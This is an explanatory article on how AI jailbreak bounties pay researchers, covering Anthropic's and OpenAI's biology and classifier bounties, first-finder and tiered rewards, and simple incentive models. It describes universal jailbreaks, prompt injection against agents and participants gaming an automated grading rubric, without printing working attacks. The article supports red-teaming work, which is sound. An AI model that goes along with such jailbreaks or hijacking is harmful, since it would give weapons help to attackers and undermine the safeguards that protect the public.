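# Payout structures and incentive design in AI jailbreak bounties

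## What a jailbreak bounty pays for

A jailbreak bounty is money that an AI developer offers to outsiders who can get past the protections on one of its models. Most of these bounties concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which answer a written request (a prompt) with text. These models learn from a very wide range of material, including some that is relevant to weapons or computer intrusion, and developers do not want them to help everyone who asks about those subjects.

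A safeguard is any measure that blocks misuse of a model. Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, quotes a description by British government bodies that separates changes to the model itself from tools around it. Developers can train the model to refuse certain requests, or try to make it unlearn dangerous knowledge. They can also add classifiers, separate models that block inputs or outputs they classify as harmful. Many developers also monitor accounts for signs of abuse.

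A jailbreak is an input or method that makes a model give help its safeguards should refuse. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across a whole class of forbidden requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says a universal jailbreak is closer to a recipe for repeatedly getting harmful, accurate information than to a single toxic remark. Each programme sets its own test for universality. In Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, from 2024, a method counted as universal if it got the model to answer a defined number of specific harmful questions.

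Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws under published rules. A hired red team usually earns a fee for its time regardless of what it finds, while a bounty hunter earns nothing until the owner accepts a result. Software companies ran bounties long before AI developers did, and jailbreak programmes use the same vocabulary and often the same hosting platforms.

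### A software report from scope to fix

Suppose a researcher notices that any logged-in user of GitLab, a platform for storing and building software, can open a stranger's private project. She checks the scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw the company will pay for, and then writes up her proof. According to the *Post-Submission Guide* from HackerOne, which hosts bounties for GitLab and many other companies, a good report lists numbered steps to reproduce the flaw and explains what an attacker could do with it.

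Next, in triage, analysts repeat her steps and decide whether the report is valid, typically within two to four business days. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* describes how an engineer at the company checks for duplicates in earlier reports and the company's own list of known issues. If the flaw is new, the engineer rates its severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard for scoring flaws based on facts such as whether an attacker needs an account. The score guides the size of the bounty. GitLab pays part of the larger awards at triage and, after 30 days, may pay an approved award before anyone has confirmed the fix.

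Engineers then write a patch, which the researcher may retest. HackerOne's *Report States* defines a report as resolved when nobody can reproduce the flaw any longer. GitLab publishes the details 90 days after releasing the patch.

GitLab usually pays nothing for a duplicate report of a known flaw, but it pays the difference if the new report demonstrates a higher severity. HackerOne also lets a company mark several reports as duplicates when one fix resolves them all, so in software the fix helps determine how many flaws are counted.

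### A jailbreak report through the same steps

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) also runs on HackerOne. Researchers apply, and those Anthropic accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They receive a confidential set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of the company's latest model with its live classifiers. The program covers only universal jailbreaks that defeat those classifiers and draw out detailed information on biological threats.

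The researcher's proof consists of her method and the answers it produced. At triage, Anthropic uses an internal rubric to judge how detailed and accurate those answers are. It pays on a sliding scale up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak. The rules do not define what makes a jailbreak novel or set a date for a fix. The researcher may not publish her method without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has resolved the problem.

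It is harder to tell whether a jailbreak works than whether a software flaw does. The GitLab flaw either gives access to the stranger's project or doesn't, but a jailbroken answer may be complete, vague, or fluent and wrong in the one step that matters, and only a grader who knows the biology can tell. In a July 2026 post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged that the field had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity and proposed a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Graders score four things: how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The total sets a minimum level that graders may raise but not lower. If the first score is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak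 is rated CJS-0.

In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbreak leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. This would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output scores zero. The grader therefore has to know what attackers can already do without the model, which changes from month to month.

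Developers also grade jailbreaks of their own models. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave of the non-profit FAR.AI argue that a company which advertises its model's resistance to attack has a motive to understate a successful one. GitLab scores its own flaws too, but it uses a public formula that researchers can work through themselves, whereas a jailbreak hunter can't check a grade based on an unseen rubric. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full marking scheme for questions about biological weapons would come close to an answer sheet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a rubric detailed enough for a domain expert to apply, with an independent appeal, which seems workable without publishing the answers.

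Language models also answer differently from run to run, which makes reports hard to verify. Google had left jailbreaks out of its own bounty, but it met this problem during a year of paying for other flaws in its AI products. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says that when staff fail to reproduce a report, they cannot tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour appears only about once in a hundred attempts. If an attack succeeds with probability q on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. At q = 1%, a hundred attempts still miss it 37% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it takes 299 attempts. Small differences between related models, or a later round of training, can also make a flaw disappear and come back.

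Different jailbreaks can also produce the same result. Google, which pays only the first reporter, doubted that it could write fair rules on duplicate jailbreaks, and suggested that any given model might have infinitely many jailbreaks. A reworded prompt may use a different method or add nothing new. For FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, recombined them automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that combinations of simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. The researchers found none in the two strongest models on the leaderboard, so jailbreaks are abundant for some models and methods of attack, but not necessarily for all language models.

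Repair also differs. The law firm Burges Salmon summarises two exercises on OpenAI products. In one, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that acts on the user's behalf, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. In the other, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which led to changes in the product, policy enforcement and classifier training.

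Retraining a classifier or lowering its threshold also blocks some legitimate requests, a side effect that a patch for the GitLab flaw would not normally have. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the mostly harmless requests near forbidden ones that its classifiers block as a precaution. It set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models and accepted more refusals of legitimate work. A developer can nearly always stop one reported jailbreak by widening the margin. Whether the fix justifies the extra refusals is a separate judgement, and the bounty hunter has no part in it.

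### Why ordinary bounties leave jailbreaks out

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Companies that do pay for bugs often deliberately exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI excluded them when it launched its security bounty in April 2023, as TechTarget reported at the time. OpenAI explains in the bounty's rules that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and sends people who want to report them to a separate form.

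Google added that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. That reasoning suits a rude answer much better than a weapons recipe, which can harm people outside the conversation. When Google opened a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025, it still excluded jailbreaks and pointed researchers to the feedback buttons in its products, as SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those buttons and found no acknowledgement and no place to describe a method rather than a single bad response. They also dispute Google's view that repairs need long-term work, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Such defences would answer the complaint about speed, but it is unclear how many harmless requests they would also block.

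OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for abuse and safety problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. Much of it concerns agents, AI products that browse, run code or operate other software for a user. The central case is third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text, for instance on a web page, that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak data or take a harmful action. The programme also covers agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions such as bans. Rewards reach $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and OpenAI sets the amounts at its discretion.

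For prompt injection and data theft, OpenAI requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. An attack that works half the time will succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 97% of the time, so a triager can quickly see that the flaw is real, although confirming the rate takes longer. A flaw can therefore qualify for a bounty even if it appears only some of the time.

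Jailbreaks are nevertheless still out of scope, and the remaining obstacle seems to be the requirement for a specific fix. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes OpenAI's statement that the programme exists to "reward for bug fixes" and cannot pay for general product improvements. An eligible issue must come with a clear set of steps to address it. A hijacked agent has an identifiable victim and often a specific component to repair, while a jailbreak that gets a model to discuss pathogens may have neither.

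OpenAI instead refers jailbreak hunters to private campaigns on particular harms, chiefly biology. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology campaign into an ongoing programme that requires an application and an NDA. These campaigns get around the difficulties by narrowing the task. The developer chooses the model and the questions in advance and states what counts as success. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, for example, required a single prompt that got the model to answer all five questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. If the developer pays only for the first success, it also has little need to decide whether a second one is a duplicate.

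### When taking part is worth it

British officials at the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI welcomed bounties for safeguard bypasses but listed the incentives that participants need among the unanswered questions, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported. A simple inequality helps to organise that question. A researcher has reason to take part if

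(chance of being paid × reward) + other benefits > hours × hourly value of time + participation cost

or, in symbols, p × R + B > h × w + C.

Her expected pay is p × R, where R is the reward in dollars and p is her chance of receiving it. Payment depends on at least three conditions: she must find a jailbreak, it must count as new or as the first, and the grader must accept it. If a programme pays different amounts for different results, p × R becomes the sum of each payment multiplied by its probability. B covers everything else of value, such as practice, reputation or free access to a model. HackerOne adds seven reputation points for a resolved report and subtracts five for one that contains no valid issue. GitLab offers a year's free licence after three valid reports.

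On the other side, h is the number of hours she expects to spend, and w is the value of an hour spent on her outside option, the best other use of her time. C is the burden of taking part before any reward, including the application and secrecy terms.

Anthropic's top award is $35,000, and the other figures in this example are invented. A researcher works 80 hours, valued at $100 an hour, has $500 in participation costs and gains $1,000 in other benefits. She breaks even when her chance of being paid, p, is (8,000 + 500 − 1,000) / 35,000, or about 21%. If she has a 50% chance of finding a method, a 50% chance that it is new and an 80% chance that the grader agrees, p is 20% and she should not take part. If p were 5%, the reward would have to be $150,000 for her to break even.

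The inequality treats a 5% chance of $35,000 as equal to a certain $1,750, but someone with rent to pay may prefer the certain payment. It also depends on her beliefs about p, which are hard to form when she can't see the rubric. R doesn't have to be positive. Anthropic's reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 pays nothing, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that anyone can submit without an NDA and may publish once the timing suits both sides. These terms keep C low and make B larger for someone who wants public credit.

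Developers can structure the payout in several ways, each affecting different terms of the inequality. A first-finder reward goes only to the first person or team to meet the stated goal, so p falls with each capable rival. A tiered reward rises with the number of levels passed or the severity of the finding, so partial success also earns money. A prize pool is a fixed total that the organiser divides among participants by published rules, so one person's R depends on how well the others do. A leaderboard ranks participants publicly, often to divide a prize pool, and a high rank adds to B even when it brings little money. An invitation-only programme admits only people the developer has invited or whose applications it has accepted, which raises C for outsiders and reduces competition among those admitted.

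## Rewards for the first finder

OpenAI used a first-finder rule in each of the three biology bounties it opened between July 2025 and April 2026. It has since replaced them with a continuing programme whose public terms do not specify whether anyone after the first finder can win the main reward.

### From $25,000 to $50,000

The first bounty covered ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) required participants to get answers to ten questions about biological and chemical safety. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear all ten with one prompt in a clean chat, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. It could also pay smaller sums for partial wins, at its discretion.

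The prize for getting all ten answers with one prompt was $15,000 more than the $10,000 prize for getting them with several. A single prompt is easier to pass on to someone with no skill at jailbreaking. But an attacker who only wants the ten answers loses little by needing several prompts, so the failure covered by the $10,000 prize could matter almost as much.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the ten questions and both prizes when testing of GPT-5 began that September. It added a requirement that the prompt not trigger moderation, the checks that flag or block suspicious use.

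In April 2026, OpenAI cut the number of questions from ten to five for GPT-5.5, kept the $25,000 reward for the first universal jailbreak and dropped the fixed second prize. Only the version in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding app, was in scope. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. Fewer questions should make a challenge easier, other things being equal. A prompt with an independent 80% chance on each question would clear five about 33% of the time and ten about 11%. But outsiders can't tell whether the five questions are harder than the earlier ten without seeing them.

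In March 2026, OpenAI still said it ran its private campaigns periodically, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). On 9 July it made the biology bounty continuous, starting with GPT-5.6, and raised the reward to $50,000. The higher reward also applied to GPT-5.5 for the remaining 18 days of its test.

In its July announcement, OpenAI offers $50,000 for "a universal jailbreak", without the word "first". The reward may still be only for the first finder, since OpenAI wrote that it had raised an existing reward, which had that limit. Alternatively, every qualifying jailbreak may now earn $50,000. That would suit a continuing programme better, because a prize that only one person can win leaves little to search for afterwards, at least until the next model. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* also described the payout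 without mentioning a first finder. Accepted participants may know the answer from unpublished terms.

OpenAI has not named a winner of any round in its bounty announcements, but its secrecy terms mean it could have paid someone without the public knowing. It is also unclear which models are now in scope. In late October 2026, OpenAI still listed GPT-5.6 "and going forward" and named no newer model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI had promised to tell its researchers about changes in scope, so they may already be testing newer models.

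### How the race model works

In *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024) built a mathematical model of the race to find a severe software flaw. The players are a software vendor, N expert researchers who report flaws for a reward, and M attackers who exploit them. The model also includes less skilled researchers, but they look only for minor flaws.

The vendor first chooses when to release its software and how much to pay for a severe flaw. Researchers and attackers see the bounty and then simultaneously decide how hard to search. Only the first to find the flaw gains anything. A winning researcher collects the bounty R plus the value of the recognition, B. A winning attacker makes an illicit gain G, for instance from a ransom or from selling the flaw.

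If everyone searches equally hard, all N + M competitors have the same chance of coming first. Someone who puts in more effort than her average rival does better than that:

chance of being first = (1 + own effort − average effort of rivals) / (N + M)

Effort here is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that five researchers and five attackers each put in 0.3. Everyone has a 10% chance of winning, and each side wins half the time. If the researchers raise their effort to 0.75 while the attackers stay at 0.3, each researcher's chance rises to 12.5% and each attacker's falls to 7.5%, so researchers win 62.5% of the races.

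A bigger bounty is one way to raise their effort. Searching gets more expensive the harder someone searches, because in the model its cost grows with the square of effort. A researcher therefore adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it adds to her expected reward. She stops at

effort = K × (R + B) / (d × (N + M))

where K is the chance that a severe flaw survived the vendor's own testing and d measures how costly it is to search. If R + B rises two and a half times, so does her effort, as in the example.

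The attackers' formula replaces R + B with G and d with their own search cost. The bounty doesn't appear in it, so attackers search as hard as before but lose the race more often. In this model, someone always finds a flaw if it exists, so any increase in researchers' chance of finding it first lowers attackers' chance by the same amount. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, prefer a version in which each competitor's chance of winning depends on the ratio of their effort to their rivals'. In that version, attackers also adjust their effort when researchers search harder.

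In Gal-Or and colleagues' model, each researcher puts in less effort as the number of competitors grows, because she is less likely to win. They conclude that a vendor running a private programme should invite fewer researchers than the number of attackers it expects. For ten attackers, their formula gives about five researchers.

The best bounty for the vendor rises with the vendor's loss from an attack and with the attackers' potential gain. It also rises if AI tools make searching cheaper for attackers than for researchers. It falls by 50 cents for each dollar of value that researchers get from recognition. OpenAI's secrecy terms limit how much recognition it can offer, so by this reasoning it should pay more cash.

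This calculation includes only the vendor's own losses, such as repairs, fines and lost customers. If someone used a jailbreak to help build a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on people with no connection to the developer. A bounty that maximises the developer's profit could therefore be far too low for everyone else.

Gal-Or and colleagues also find that a bounty leads the vendor to release its software earlier, because outsiders take over part of the search. They caution that this may not hold for vendors that are slow to check reports and deploy fixes. That caution seems especially relevant to jailbreaks that require a round of classifier training to fix.

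### Where jailbreaks differ

In the race model, an attacker who exploits a flaw alerts the vendor, which then closes it to everyone else. Gal-Or and colleagues acknowledge exceptions in a footnote, including attacks with low visibility. Jailbreaks may normally have low visibility. A company hit by ransomware soon knows about it, but someone who gets a chatbot to explain part of a weapons process has not yet harmed anyone who would notice.

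Since the GPT-5 round, OpenAI has required a winning prompt to avoid triggering moderation. An attacker using the same prompt would probably get past those checks too. Account monitoring might still reveal a pattern later, or staff might find the method circulating online, but OpenAI can't rely on either.

Researchers compete for the prize only with one another, because an attacker who jailbreaks the model unnoticed doesn't stop a researcher from winning it. A researcher's discovery also doesn't stop the attacker until the developer has fixed the problem. A higher bounty can still help by leading to an earlier fix, but speeding up researchers doesn't automatically set attackers back.

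The model also assumes that both sides are looking for the same flaw, an assumption that Oyama and colleagues question even for software. They cite figures from RAND, a US research organisation, on how often separate searchers find the same flaw. The rate was under 1% over 90 days and about 40% over 14 years. The shorter period is closer to the few months between one AI model and the next, although figures for software may not carry over to jailbreaks.

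A system can have several weaknesses at once. According to OpenAI, AISI reported weaknesses in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 over repeated rounds between May and August 2025, in which AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI probed again. Not every report was necessarily of a universal jailbreak, but the pattern suggests that fixing one weakness often left others.

The protection a bounty provides depends heavily on how many jailbreaks each fix closes. Suppose a model has twenty universal jailbreaks, all equally easy to find, and an attacker knows one of them. If a researcher reports one at random, a fix that closes only that one has a 5% chance of stopping the attacker, while a fix that closes ten related jailbreaks has a 50% chance.

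The race model fits better where jailbreaks are scarce, as they may be in the two strongest models on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Even there, an attacker who finds the one remaining jailbreak may be able to use it without revealing it.

### A race with ten entrants

If ten equally able entrants compete for a $25,000 reward and there is a 30% chance that at least one of them succeeds, the expected payout is $7,500, or $750 for each entrant. At $100 an hour, that covers 7.5 hours of work, ignoring other benefits and costs.

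Even if one of the ten entrants were certain to win the prize, they could expect only $2,500 each on average, enough to pay for 25 hours of work. An 80-hour search therefore makes no financial sense for the average entrant, though it might for someone much better than the rest. If one entrant has a 20% chance of winning and the other nine share a 10% chance, she can expect $5,000 and each of them less than $280. The first-finder rule therefore appeals most to people who are confident in their own ability, including some who overestimate it.

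With a $50,000 prize, the ten equal entrants can expect $1,500 each, or 15 hours' pay, if nothing else changes. In the race model, they would also search harder, which should raise the chance of success above 30%.

A higher reward may also attract more people. Oyama and colleagues add this to the race model by letting researchers join until the expected payoff just covers the cost of taking part. Suppose each entrant spends 7.5 hours, worth $750, and the developer admits everyone who applies. The number who join then depends on whether newcomers bring anything new.

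If everyone tries the same methods, the chance that somebody succeeds stays at 30%. People stop entering once there are twenty participants, each again expecting $750. The developer has then doubled its reward without improving its chance of learning about a jailbreak.

At the other extreme, each entrant has an independent chance of success. If ten people together have a 30% chance, each has about a 3.5% chance. Twenty entrants would then have a 51% chance of producing at least one success, and each would win $1,275 on average. More people would join until there were 58, when the chance of at least one success would be 87%.

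| Reward | Entrants | Chance that anyone succeeds | Expected pay each | Hours covered at $100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $25,000 | 10 | 30% | $750 | 7.5 |
| $50,000 | 10 | 30% | $1,500 | 15 |
| $50,000 | 20, all using the same methods | 30% | $750 | 7.5 |
| $50,000 | 20, with independent chances | 51% | $1,275 | 12.8 |
| $50,000 | 58, with independent chances | 87% | $753 | 7.5 |

Real entrants would fall in between, since many will know the same published tricks and a few will have their own. OpenAI also chooses its participants, so it can accept far fewer than 58 and look for people with different backgrounds.

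Some jailbreak researchers could look for software vulnerabilities instead. OpenAI's security bounty now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A researcher choosing between the two programmes would need to compare her odds of earning a reward as well as the top rewards.

### What the rule encourages and discourages

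A first-finder rule gives researchers a strong reason to submit quickly. Someone with a working jailbreak gains little by polishing it or holding it back, because a rival could submit one first. The developer therefore learns of the problem early. It also knows the most it will have to pay, which for the main prize on GPT-5.5 was initially $25,000 however many jailbreaks existed. With one winner, it seldom has to decide whether two methods are the same, a question that often causes disputes over duplicates in software bounties.

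Late entrants are at a disadvantage. OpenAI accepted applications for the GPT-5.5 round until 22 June, when the earliest participants could already have been testing for almost eight weeks. A participant accepted that day had five weeks left and no assurance that the prize was still available, because OpenAI did not promise in the published terms to tell participants if somebody won.

The rule also makes it risky to share partial results. Suppose one researcher's prompt works on half the questions and another's works on the rest. Either could use the other's prompt to win alone. Under the 2025 rules, they could have formed a team and split the $10,000 prize for clearing every question with several prompts. In the GPT-5.5 round, they would have depended on a discretionary award of unknown size.

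Once someone has won, a researcher working on a completely different jailbreak has no fixed reward, even though the developer needs to know about her method just as much. If she hears about the win, she may well stop. Her method will then keep working unless the fix for the first jailbreak happens to block it too.

Partial awards are one remedy. OpenAI has kept them in the continuing programme, so a researcher with an incomplete method has some reason to report it. But because the amount is discretionary, she can't predict it when deciding whether to take part.

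Paying for each distinct method would end the race between researchers. Anthropic's biology programme already works this way. In the $50,000 example with ten entrants and independent chances, this would raise each entrant's expected pay only from $1,500 to about $1,750, because two or more entrants are unlikely to succeed. With 58 entrants, expected pay would rise from about $750 to $1,750, and the developer's expected bill would rise from about $44,000 to $102,000. The $1,750 and $102,000 figures assume that every successful entrant finds a different method.

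The developer would also have to decide what counts as a different jailbreak. One practical test is to fix the first jailbreak and then try the second on the repaired model. If the second still works, the developer has something new to fix. The test would be unreliable after a very narrow repair, since a reworded version of the first jailbreak might pass as a new method. Using it still seems fairer than paying only for the first discovery, and the developer could limit the cost by paying less for the second and third.

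A reward that renews with each model gives late entrants and previous losers another chance to win. It also prompts people to test again after the safeguards change, and those changes do not always make a model more resistant. SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with its separate biological classifiers switched off and found that it rarely refused requests about evading screening, unlike earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. The variants with full production safeguards refused throughout, so the weakness was in one layer and was not a jailbreak of the finished product.

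But renewal weakens the pressure to report immediately. A researcher with two methods can submit one and save the other for the next model. Someone who had a single method for GPT-5.5 in June and expected the reward to double would have done better on average by waiting if she thought there was more than a 50% chance that the method would still work and the reward would still be unclaimed. OpenAI doubled the reward a few weeks later, for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI could reduce the temptation to wait by promising to top up recent awards whenever it raises the reward, which would cost little as long as there are few winners.

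## Tiered levels and payment for partial success

With a tiered reward, researchers know in advance how much they will earn for each further step, whereas OpenAI's awards for partial success are discretionary. Developers can measure the steps by questions answered, levels cleared or the severity of the finding. Anthropic has run bounties with questions and levels, and it drafted a severity scale in 2026.

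### Ten questions and $95,000

In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of a safeguard it had not yet released. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme and its results. The safeguard consisted of two classifiers around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One checked what the user wrote, and the other checked the answer as the model produced it and could stop it partway through.

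Eight hundred people applied and Anthropic invited 405 of them, based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. The invitees included university professors, professional red teamers and newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

Participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The more questions a jailbreak got the model to answer, the more Anthropic paid for the report. To grade the answers, Anthropic first asked a model without safeguards the same questions and used its responses to write a rubric of key facts for each one. A grading model then checked how many of those facts appeared in a participant's answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average for the model without safeguards.

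For most of the programme, participants could submit a jailbreak, learn which answers had passed and try once more. They didn't see their exact scores, but they still got more feedback than a real attacker would, since someone without scientific training can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

Participants submitted 113 reports over two months. No report passed on all ten questions, and only nine passed on more than six. Anthropic still paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for surveys about how long people had worked, at $50 a response. The other $92,000 or so averages roughly $800 per report, but it was probably spread unevenly, since only a little over 30 reports passed on the easiest question and four passed on the hardest.

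Anthropic paid participants in this programme $95,000 for partial jailbreaks, although none of them found a universal one. The common belief that nobody earned anything may come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper. The post is shorter and mentions the $15,000 offer and the failure to find a universal jailbreak, but leaves out the $95,000.

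One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic investigated and found that it had deployed the classifiers incorrectly, which let through up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a defeat of the classifiers. The difference would not matter to an attacker, so a developer has good reason to pay for such reports too.

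The result also applies to an unusually strict safeguard. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a public product. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the prototype, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic was more cautious in public and reported "over 3,000" hours, which corresponds to the bottom of that range. The researchers based their estimate on usage logs calibrated with the survey answers, and they warn that people may have overstated their hours.

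### Passing the test without beating the safeguard

The most successful participants mostly exploited the scoring. They got the model to produce answers with enough of the expected facts to pass, but Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's. The rubric also did not reliably separate harmless background knowledge from information that would help someone build a weapon.

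Exploiting the rubric wasn't necessarily cheating, since Anthropic had offered money for answers that passed, and it was apparently easier than defeating the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues remark that attackers tend to target the weakest component of a system, which in this case was the evaluation. Part of the $95,000 therefore paid for the discovery of flaws in the grading, which was useful to Anthropic but wasn't the purpose of the bounty.

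When the researchers regraded the reports and required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report passed on more than five questions. The best participant passed on six across all their reports combined. These results may understate what participants could have achieved. Anthropic paid once an answer had half that much detail, so nobody had a financial reason to aim for the higher standard.

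At a hypothetical rate of $1,500 per question, which would add up to the $15,000 maximum, a participant with six answers at half detail would have earned $9,000. Getting one more question to half detail would have added $1,500, while bringing all six answers up to full detail would have added nothing. Participants would therefore have done better to look for more half-detail answers. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found more powerful attacks with sufficient incentives. The failure to pass all ten questions at half detail is better evidence of the safeguard's strength, because participants had a financial incentive to reach that level.

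For its later automated tests, Anthropic added a check that an output answered the original harmful question. A bounty could go further and withhold part of each large award until a human expert had read the answers. Only nine reports went above six questions, so this would have taken little expert time, and participants would have had less to gain from answers that merely scored well with the grading model.

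Anthropic has since raised its top reward twice. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 in 2025 for universal jailbreaks of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The continuing biology programme now pays up to $35,000 on a sliding scale, which gives researchers a reason to keep improving an answer after it reaches the halfway mark. The published offer covers only universal jailbreaks, so it is less clear whether a method that works on only some of the questions still earns anything.

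### Eight levels in public

On 3 February 2025, Anthropic put a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the classifiers online and invited the public to attack it for a week. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no prize at first. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quoted a Twitter user who complained that the company was "having the community do your work for you with no reward".

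On 5 February, Anthropic added a $10,000 prize for the first person to pass all eight levels and a $20,000 prize for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* instead describes the smaller prize as a reward for passing with several different jailbreaks. The winner used several, so the difference did not affect the outcome.

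Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its results chart also shows 339 people passing the first level, so the participant count may leave out people who tried that level and failed. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four individuals or teams did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic had planned to pay at most $30,000 but decided to reward all four, paying $55,000 in total.

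| Winner | How they passed all eight levels | Payment |
|---|---|---:|
| Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova | One universal jailbreak | $20,000 |
| Valen Tagliabue | Several jailbreaks, first to finish | $10,000 |
| Hunter Senft-Grupp | One borderline-universal jailbreak | Part of the remaining $25,000 |
| Andres Aldana | Several jailbreaks | Part of the remaining $25,000 |

Senft-Grupp's method was nearly universal, but it needed substantial changes for some questions, and he had to supply parts of the last answer himself. Under the posted rules, he and Aldana would have received nothing.

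The challenge had eight levels but no tiered reward. Two people passed level seven but not level eight, and earned nothing. Participants could still see from the levels how far they had got, and Anthropic could see where people became stuck.

An automated grader again decided who passed. It compared each answer with one from an unguarded model. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those on level four, and most people ran it again. Anthropic later calculated that a rerun would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions, and it regraded the work of the two people who had stopped at level eight. Such errors matter more when prizes go to whoever finishes first, because even a short delay can change the winner.

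The prizes may have helped to produce the four successes, which all came at least three days after Anthropic announced the prizes. But by then participants had also had more time to learn from their failures. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, so tricks that worked early in the week kept working. On a live product, it could have updated its defences and investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers. The grader also gave participants immediate feedback, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked.

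The public challenge produced a universal jailbreak for $55,000, while the closed programme produced none for $95,000. Other differences between the two could have affected the result, so it doesn't show that all-or-nothing prizes work better. The public challenge had fewer questions, all about chemical weapons, and was open to far more people. Anthropic had also been working on a version of the classifiers that refused far fewer harmless requests than the prototype and, in tests on ordinary traffic, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points.

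### Three ways to pay for the same results

An invented example isolates the effect of the payment rule. Suppose five researchers work on a ten-level challenge and clear two, four, six, eight and ten levels respectively. The developer offers a top reward of $15,000 to each researcher, with no limit on the number of winners, and considers three rules:

- all-or-nothing pays $15,000 for ten levels and nothing for fewer
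- linear pays $1,500 for each level
- steeply rising pays $15,000 × (levels cleared / 10)³.

| Levels cleared | All-or-nothing | Linear | Steeply rising |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | $0 | $3,000 | $120 |
| 4 | $0 | $6,000 | $960 |
| 6 | $0 | $9,000 | $3,240 |
| 8 | $0 | $12,000 | $7,680 |
| 10 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| **Total** | **$15,000** | **$45,000** | **$27,000** |

The totals depend heavily on the best researcher. Without her, the developer would pay nothing under the all-or-nothing rule, $30,000 under the linear rule and $12,000 under the steep one. Anthropic was in a similar position in 2024, when it paid for many partial results but received no complete one.

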